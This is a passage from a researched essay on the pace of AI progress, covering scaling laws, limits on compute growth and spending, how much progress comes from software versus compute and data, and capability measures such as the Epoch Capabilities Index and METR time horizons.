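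Adding a floor doesn't reduce the compute needed for the improvement, though. By the same formula, only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was reducible, so 49 times more compute would have lowered its total loss by 4%. We can't tell from the formula whether that 4% is trivial or contains most of what people want from a model.

Critics' main opponents reply that spending has also grown exponentially. When compute grows fivefold each year, the reducible loss falls by about 25% a year. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result. And companies care about a model's revenue, which may rise much faster than its loss falls. An AI system that can do a week of programming unaided might be worth far more than one that can do an hour.

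This reply explains past progress well, but it implies that future progress depends on spending. Keeping up the same pace takes five times as much compute each year as the year before. Epoch AI finds that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. If that growth stopped, improvement from scaling would soon become very slow.

### Why one recipe might suit many tasks

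Researchers don't agree on why the loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question unresolved and notes that explanations for simpler measures of error are hard to extend to the loss that language models use. Two theories are prominent.

One explanation is geometric. Real text varies in far fewer ways than random strings of letters do, so we can picture it as lying on a surface with a limited number of dimensions, d. A model learns what to predict at certain points on this surface and fills in the gaps between them. Halving the gaps takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat sheet and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If the error shrinks as a power of the gap, the loss follows a power law in the number of points, with an exponent inversely proportional to d.

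This theory predicts that the exponent depends much more on the data than on the network's design, which fits what Kaplan and colleagues found. They also roughly interpret the exponent as the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody knows the number of dimensions, d, in advance. The exponent for model size is 0.076 in the formula without a floor and 0.348 in the one with a floor, so the implied number of dimensions differs more than fourfold between them.

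The other theory treats knowledge as a huge collection of separate facts and skills. Some, such as basic grammar, help with prediction all the time, while others help once in a million words. The model learns the common ones first. If usefulness falls off as a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, then the loss from everything not yet learned also follows a power law. A larger model has room for more skills, and more data provides enough examples to learn the rare ones.

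On this theory, a single ability can appear quite suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. Its simplest version also predicts the exponent for data from the exponent for size. If the exponent for size is 0.348, the exponent for data should be 0.348 / 1.348, or about 0.26. Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366, so the simplest version is at best incomplete.

In both theories, the complexity is in the data. The recipe can stay simple because text contains a huge number of increasingly rare patterns, and a larger model trained for longer learns more of them. Scaling would fail on data that a small model could learn completely, or on data that was mostly noise.

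The theory of separate skills also gives some support to the sceptic. If models learn rare skills last, they will learn skills at the edge of human knowledge very late, because few people have written about them. Ordinary web text has much more celebrity gossip than advanced mathematics. Developers can get around this by collecting or producing more examples of the skill they want, so that models can learn it with much less compute. But somebody first has to produce good examples, which is harder when the task isn't verifiable.

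### Lower loss and useful abilities

The loss is an average over everything in the text, including jokes, misspelled forum posts and the names of strangers. Most of this text has nothing to do with the abilities that people pay for. Kaplan and colleagues imagine adding a string of random tokens to every passage. The total loss would rise by a fixed amount, and any later improvement would be a smaller percentage of the total, although the model had learned just as much. They suggest that a small reduction in the distance from the floor could mean a large gain in ability.

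For example, the total losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 1% under the refitted formula, but their exam scores differed by more than seven points.

Long tasks can magnify small differences even more. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90%. The models differ by less than one percentage point on each step, but only the second is reliable enough to be much use.

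Adding compute and data can also bring less improvement than expected. Grok 4 was trained on more text than any other model at the time, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not consider it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. One suspected reason was that xAI lacked some of its competitors' improvements in method. A model may also lower its loss on general text by learning things that the evaluators did not test.

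A scaling law can help a company forecast the loss of its next model, but not what the model will be able to do. Its small exponent doesn't show that progress in abilities must be slow, nor does its smooth curve show that any particular ability is coming. Sceptics and optimists both need measurements of the abilities themselves.

### How far the word "scaling" has stretched

The well-established scaling laws cover a fairly narrow case, in which a developer trains larger models on more text of the same kind and measures their loss on similar text. AI companies now use "scaling" for much else, including choosing better text, extending reinforcement learning and giving a reasoning model more time to think. More compute plausibly helps in all these cases, but the evidence that it helps at a predictable rate is weaker.

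When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published graphs of the model's accuracy on difficult school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, whether that compute was used for reinforcement learning or for thinking about each problem. This suggests that steady gains from exponential increases in compute extend beyond predicting text. But accuracy can't go above 100%, and a curve for one model on one test is much weaker evidence than a formula fitted to hundreds of models.

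Reinforcement learning also takes more than computing power, because developers have to keep building harder tasks with reliable ways to check the answers. Once a model has solved all its practice tasks, more training on them teaches it very little. No published scaling formula for reinforcement learning is as widely accepted as those for training models to predict text. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger training runs once it worked out how to scale the later stages of training productively.

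Even the established kind of scaling doesn't work automatically. For most of the history of neural networks, training often became unstable or stopped improving when people made the networks bigger. Scaling works only if signals can pass through dozens of layers without growing out of control or fading away, the training algorithm stays stable, and thousands of chips work together for months. A programming error that hardly affects a small model can ruin a large one.

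The sceptic is therefore right that repeating the recipe takes skill and constant repair work. But this work differs from waiting for a scientific breakthrough, because engineers can usually tell when a training run is failing and can test many fixes on small models first.

### What could end the growth in compute

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold and sees hints of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant. Chip supply is growing half as fast as training compute has grown since 2020.

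The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of it, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* explains. If a company's largest run used 1% of the world's AI computing power this year, and that share doubled every year, its largest run would need all of the world's AI computing power in less than seven years. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, halving the reducible loss would take between four and five years, compared with two to three at the recent pace.

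Companies have also gained compute by training for longer. The length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. They would then have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

The leading companies still have some room to grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest known site in November 2026 had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and Meta plans to have a site with the equivalent of 3.7 million by January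 2028.

Electricity may become a constraint, but probably not immediately. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that training a leading model could take more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Today's largest AI data centres use almost one gigawatt, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. According to S&P Global's account of the same forecast, gigawatt-scale training runs are likely by 2028, but further growth is less certain, partly because power lines and power stations take time to build. Epoch AI found that the shortages in chip manufacturing in 2025 were in memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together.

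Text is harder to increase than electricity. By the formula with a floor, a model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter, so a training run the size of Grok 4's should use roughly 40 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, the recommended amount of text more than doubles each year, but the amount people write does not. Developers can reuse good text, pay experts to write more or have models generate it. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which models train on their own attempts. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results can be checked, so a shortage of text would probably make AI's abilities more uneven before it stopped progress.

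Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that growth in all the main inputs could continue to 2030. It named a change in investors' mood, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Investors now have more reason to hesitate. Using data up to early 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing by 23%. It projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. The five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and took in $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Spending had last exceeded cash in 2011.

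All five companies can keep spending after they run out of spare cash, because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (Cai and Sriram, 2026) reports that the company still plans to spend significantly more in 2027. But its shares fell 10% after the announcement, and a company that depends on lenders and shareholders is less free to keep multiplying its spending.

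Chip supply has grown 2.5-fold a year largely because of that spending. AI chips offer about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and spending has grown 70%, which together give growth of about 2.5-fold (1.49 × 1.70). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecast spending by the big technology companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying roughly level until 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight in an industry whose spending nearly doubled in the past year. If they are right, compute from new chips would grow after 2027 only as fast as performance per dollar improves. If growth in training compute slowed to the same rate, halving the reducible loss through scale alone would take about ten years.

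## How much of AI's progress came from scale, and how much from new ideas?

If spending on chips levels off, scaling alone will improve AI only slowly, and other sources of progress will matter more. The sceptic's second premise is that progress in AI, as in other sciences, depends on new ideas, which get harder to find. The record of other sciences is a good guide to AI's future if new ideas produced most of its gains, but that record matters less, and money matters more, if compute did.

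### Measuring better methods in units of compute

Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. This definition, from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, covers better algorithms, data and training techniques, so "software" means roughly everything except compute.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute, and a year later its engineers can match that model with 25 units. Software has improved fourfold. If the company also raises its budget to 500 units, its new model will be as good as one that would have taken 2,000 units with the old methods. Researchers call those 2,000 units the new model's effective compute. Effective compute has grown twentyfold, with a factor of five from compute and a factor of four from software. Because the two factors multiply, they are easiest to compare in doublings. Compute contributed 2.3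 doublings and software contributed 2, so software accounts for 46% of the total.

The real split may not be far from this. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, lists three estimates of software's share of AI progress, from 35% to 55%. But these shares depend on estimates of software progress that differ enormously.

### Why the estimates disagree

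In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates for the main stage of training. With error margins included, they range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

One way to estimate software progress is to pick a score on a test and see how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) does this for AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's score took 44 times less compute.

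The answer depends heavily on which score is used to measure progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image test halved every 7.7 months, a gain of about threefold a year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of more than 200,000-fold a year. Few models reach the highest scores, so a single comparison between models can determine the result. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would amount to 244 million-fold a year.

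The same data can give different estimates of algorithmic progress, depending on how the results are averaged. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated progress at many capability levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One way of combining the results gives 60× a year, while the median gives 16×.

The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each system a single capability score. They estimated the effect of compute by comparing smaller and larger models that Meta had trained with the same methods. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168 points. Among leading models, the part of the score not attributed to compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Software improvements therefore raised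 the score each year by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

That calculation relies on three families of four models each. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4× a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The less compute seems to increase capability, the more of the improvement is attributed to software.

Statistical models can also go wrong by assuming that every company has equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) roughly estimates that this assumption could lead them to overstate the rate of progress by a factor of nine.

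Prices provide separate evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies. These figures measure the cost of running models, though, and methods that make a model cheaper to run don't always make it cheaper to train.

Ho's best guess is that software progress runs at 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. This is higher than many published estimates, partly because it includes the later stages of training. Reasoning models brought large gains in those stages, but companies publish little about the compute they used. The evidence supports an estimate little more precise than "several-fold a year".

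### An idea that gained value with scale

A tenfold gain in compute efficiency each year seems too fast for what researchers changed. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At tenfold a year, the later model should use compute a million times more efficiently, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They replaced newer components of a small modern language model (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the effects were small. An older way of representing word order needed 44% more compute, an older activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) needed 17% more, and older schedules for adjusting the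 learning rate needed less than 5% more.

The effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes gave a 3.4-fold improvement, but reversing all four together showed a combined gain of only 1.3-fold. Even after adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, whereas an earlier statistical study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

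Gundlach and colleagues then trained and compared two kinds of network, LSTMs and transformers, at different sizes. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text in order and keep a running memory of it. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can look back directly at any earlier word in the passage. The transformers in the comparison had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs were similar in size.

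A transformer trained with about 10^15 operations did as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as much compute. At about 3 × 10^16 operations, the LSTM needed 26 times as much compute to match the transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. This makes it a scale-dependent innovation, a change of method that saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

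Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to about 10^23 operations, their figure for notable models in 2025, and added the other innovations. The total gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold. Switching to transformers contributed 846-fold, the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributed nearly tenfold, and everything else combined contributed less than threefold. Measured in doublings, the first two innovations, which both depend on scale, account for 91% of the total.

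### Why scale and ideas are hard to separate

If this is right, much of what researchers measured as a steady flow of new ideas was one old idea becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, the 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the smaller gain would still have come from the switch to transformers.

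There is no single correct way to divide the credit between scale and new ideas, because each made the other more useful. The transformer helped little on small computers, and the extra chips would have helped much less without it. The measured rate of progress also depends on which models researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with slightly older transformers.

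The main weakness is the extrapolation. Ho objects that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and at less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so reaching 10^23 means extending the lines by at least five orders of magnitude. A small error in their slopes can therefore change the result enormously. In a revised calculation, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold, but changing the difference between the slopes by up to a quarter gives anything from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The largest training runs now use more than a thousand times as much compute as the extrapolation covers. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they had to be.

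Some of the error could go the other way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought cites later studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, which increased with compute. The exact figures are not very reliable, but innovations that help more at larger scale probably produced much of the progress.

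They can't explain everything. Ho notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more likely explanation for that improvement.

### The work of making better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of AI's software gains came from better training text. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of text that other models had written to teach mathematics, programming and factual knowledge.

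Millidge offers this as an impression from working in the field. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel published in September 2026, tests it. The experimenters trained small models with different combinations of publicly available training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer text was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newer methods were worth a 3.7-fold increase. Using both was worth about 15-fold in total, or 1.57× a year, which is much less than the product of the two separate gains.

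This is consistent with the transformer result, because the 2019 and 2025 methods both used transformers, so the biggest change in design had already happened. Gundlach and colleagues also measured how well models predict a fixed set of ordinary web text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of training on better text.

The gains from better data may be smaller for leading models. A small model can learn only a little, so the choice of training text matters a lot. A large model can learn from a mix of good and bad text, and filtering too strictly leaves it with too little. Forethought cites one study which found that, with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. The 2019–2025 collections were also mostly different selections from the same web pages, and developers can't keep improving those selections forever.

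Companies therefore pay people to produce new data. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and programmers build copies of websites such as Airbnb for models to practise on. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply such data, at around $1 billion each in 2025. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data.

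Millidge compares current AI to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Millidge takes the need for so much human help as a sign that general AI is further away. This worry is reasonable for tasks nobody has written examples for. But needing this help also means that a company can make some progress by hiring more people, without waiting for a discovery.

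Gains from better data can also depend on compute that isn't counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

### Setting records and catching up

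Efficiency gains of this kind help companies reproduce old results with less compute, but they don't necessarily help anyone set a new record. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and attributed 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models to training compute. Improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold.

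That 5,000-fold rise makes compute look more important than it was, because the comparison starts with Llama 2 even though OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4. The 7.5-fold gain took about 20 months. Compute growing fivefold a year would have risen only about 14-fold in that time. On those figures, software contributed more than 40% of the doublings, close to the other estimates of its share.

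For models trained with less compute, methods clearly mattered a lot. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Microsoft was the most efficient, but its small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written, so part of its advantage probably comes from compute that someone else paid for.

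### Was the recipe itself hard to find?

The history of neural networks supports the sceptic. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early one, the perceptron, in 1958, but a single layer of artificial neurons could learn very little. Most researchers turned to symbolic AI, which tried to reproduce reasoning with explicit rules. Expert systems, which grew out of this work, did well in narrow areas such as medical diagnosis, but they were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their designers had not foreseen. A practical way to train networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, LSTMs followed in 1997, and AlexNet succeeded in 2012. *AI Generations* (2025) describes algorithms as limiting progress more than data or computing power did until the 2010s.

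It therefore took almost 60 years to get from the perceptron to the transformer. If language models stop improving and AI needs another idea as important as the transformer, this history gives us no reason to expect one quickly. But companies already have the transformer, so we can't infer much from those 60 years about how long they can keep improving their current models.

Improving an existing model is also less like ordinary science. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so performance can improve without a mature theory. Medical researchers can't do this, for practical and ethical reasons.

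Much of the remaining difficulty is engineering that companies don't publish. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Testing them properly takes a lot of compute. *pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made large training runs possible at all. Measures of software progress miss most of this work because they compare only runs that succeeded.

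AI can use up its easy ideas like any other field. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Tadepalli's central estimates are that each year AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient and the research staff of leading companies grows about 2.4-fold.

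These two figures imply that β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, is about 0.9 for AI software, compared with 0.2 for chips and more than 3 for the American economy. At 0.9, each doubling of efficiency would raise the number of researchers needed by about 90%. Given Tadepalli's uncertainty about efficiency returns, β could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2, and it would be higher if growing compute, rather than the researchers, produced part of the gain. By this measure, research gets harder faster in AI software than in chip-making, but probably more slowly than in most of the economy.

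### What this means for the prior

If a few ideas plus a lot of spending explain most of AI's gains, the slow arrival of new ideas matters less. One good idea can keep producing gains for years as compute grows. More compute may even make ideas easier to find. Forethought observes that at today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, so researchers would not need much insight to notice the transformer's advantage.

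But a halt in compute growth would then slow AI progress more than is usually estimated, because much of the software progress would stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. After that, even a large improvement in algorithms has no effect until companies build more data centres.

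If software gains instead came mostly from many separate ideas that work equally well at any scale, progress would continue even if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models would then improve at about half their recent pace. But companies would need a constant supply of new ideas, so the difficulty of science would apply in full. The data explanation falls in between. Companies could keep hiring experts and building practice tasks without larger training runs, but the gains would mainly be in skills that people can demonstrate or check.

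The evidence suggests that AI's progress came more from a mixture of scale-dependent innovations and better data than from a steady stream of separate discoveries. That makes chips a better reference class for AI than medicine or crops, as long as compute keeps growing. While it does, a prior of about one in ten, near the top of the earlier range, is more reasonable than one in fifty. If spending levels off after 2027, as some forecasts suggest, the prior for later years should be lower.

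## How fast are AI capabilities improving, and on which tasks?

Evidence can still substantially change a prior of about one in ten, and most of the evidence on AI progress comes from benchmarks. Each benchmark is informative only for a limited time, because early models get nearly every question wrong and later ones get nearly every question right. Epoch AI addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete.

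### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a single level of difficulty. A formula from exam design connects the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and *a* determines how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that weren't tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks.

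In this formula, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. A gain that quadruples the odds can take a model from 20% to 50% on a benchmark, and another gain of the same size takes it from 50% to 80%. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 160 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 80.

| Model | Release | ECI |
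|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

Among models that don't write out their reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year in a nearly straight line, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, close to the same line, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

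The scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, so a two-point gap between leading models is little evidence that one is more capable. The 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is far too large to be noise.

Nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 on a scale of AI ability is as big an improvement as a rise from 130 to 140. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Claims that progress is exponential, or that it has stalled, therefore partly reflect the choice of scale. This objection is sound and a good reason to prefer measures whose units mean something outside the test.

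### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to measure AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that can act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

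The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

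METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The ECI shows a similar rate of improvement. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. The two measures are not fully independent, because both rely heavily on programming tasks.

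### When the tasks became too short

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. This requires tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. Its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's Alexander Barry. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" and told people not to rely on the exact figure.

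METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November using much longer tasks, and the figure of a working week comes from this update. METR estimated how long people would take on the added tasks, so their lengths are less certain than those of tasks people have completed. Even in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

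Errors in the human times also distort the results. Barry roughly estimates that correcting them would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, as METR reported in March. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models reached each horizon less than two months later than METR's results indicated.

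Critics have also questioned the earlier trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. A reply to the post fairly points out that those 14 tasks did not produce the six-year trend, and that other collections of tasks also show exponential growth.

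Time horizons differ much more between types of task than their growth rates do. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but METR's Thomas Kwa reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. That gap is between five and seven doublings, so if horizons for screen work also double every 3.6 months, they are a year and a half to two years behind those for software.

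The idea of a time horizon may stop making sense for very long tasks. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long software project divides fairly well into pieces, and a project that takes years nearly always does. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete much larger projects by delegating parts to other agents. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because good teams also depend on everyone understanding the whole project.

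### Did progress speed up?

The switch from 6 to 14 points a year looks like an acceleration, but it is easy to see a bend in noisy data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for one using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

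For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate line for earlier models.

A flexible curve can fit past results very well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on results not used to fit it. In this process, called cross-validation, it fitted each curve to the early models' results, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more result and repeated. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

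Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several steeper curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the test can't determine the exact growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. But only about a year of its results predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The result still helps answer Lewis's objection about scales. Epoch AI built the WeirdML and mathematics indexes with the same kind of formula, and only mathematics accelerated, so the formula alone can't have produced the acceleration.

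A pair of lines describes one change of method, followed by faster but steady progress. This matters for the sceptic's third premise because the fastest period of improvement began when companies added a new kind of training, reinforcement learning, rather than just using more chips for the old method. Companies could then expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it started with a small share of their compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute.

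Some forecasters therefore expected progress to return to its older, slower rate during 2026 or 2027. The November results show no sign of this yet. Progress may even have sped up again at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tests, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

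### Why programming and mathematics came first

The measures on which AI progress has accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks with checkable answers. A computer can test a program or compare a number with the known answer in seconds, but it can't judge that quickly whether a research plan was wise. So companies have trained their models most heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

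Companies find it easiest to improve AI on tasks that a computer can mark. Benchmark designers also prefer these tasks because they want to test hundreds of models, so researchers measure AI mainly where it is easiest to improve. A general index built from such tests will overstate the pace of progress on work that a computer can't mark, even if every score in it is accurate.

In software, automatic grading can differ widely from human judgment. On SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real problems in public programming projects, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. A study summarized in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read or break something the tests don't cover.

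### Results outside software

AI's abilities extend beyond programming and mathematics. Some gene therapies travel in a protein shell called a capsid. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5.2 had found a new way to predict a whole capsid's structure. The model was accurate for 28 of the 34 capsids it attempted in Anthropic's own tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

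Mythos 5.2 also scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score, 53.9%, on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. A single round of scores shows the range of work models can do, but not how quickly they improved.

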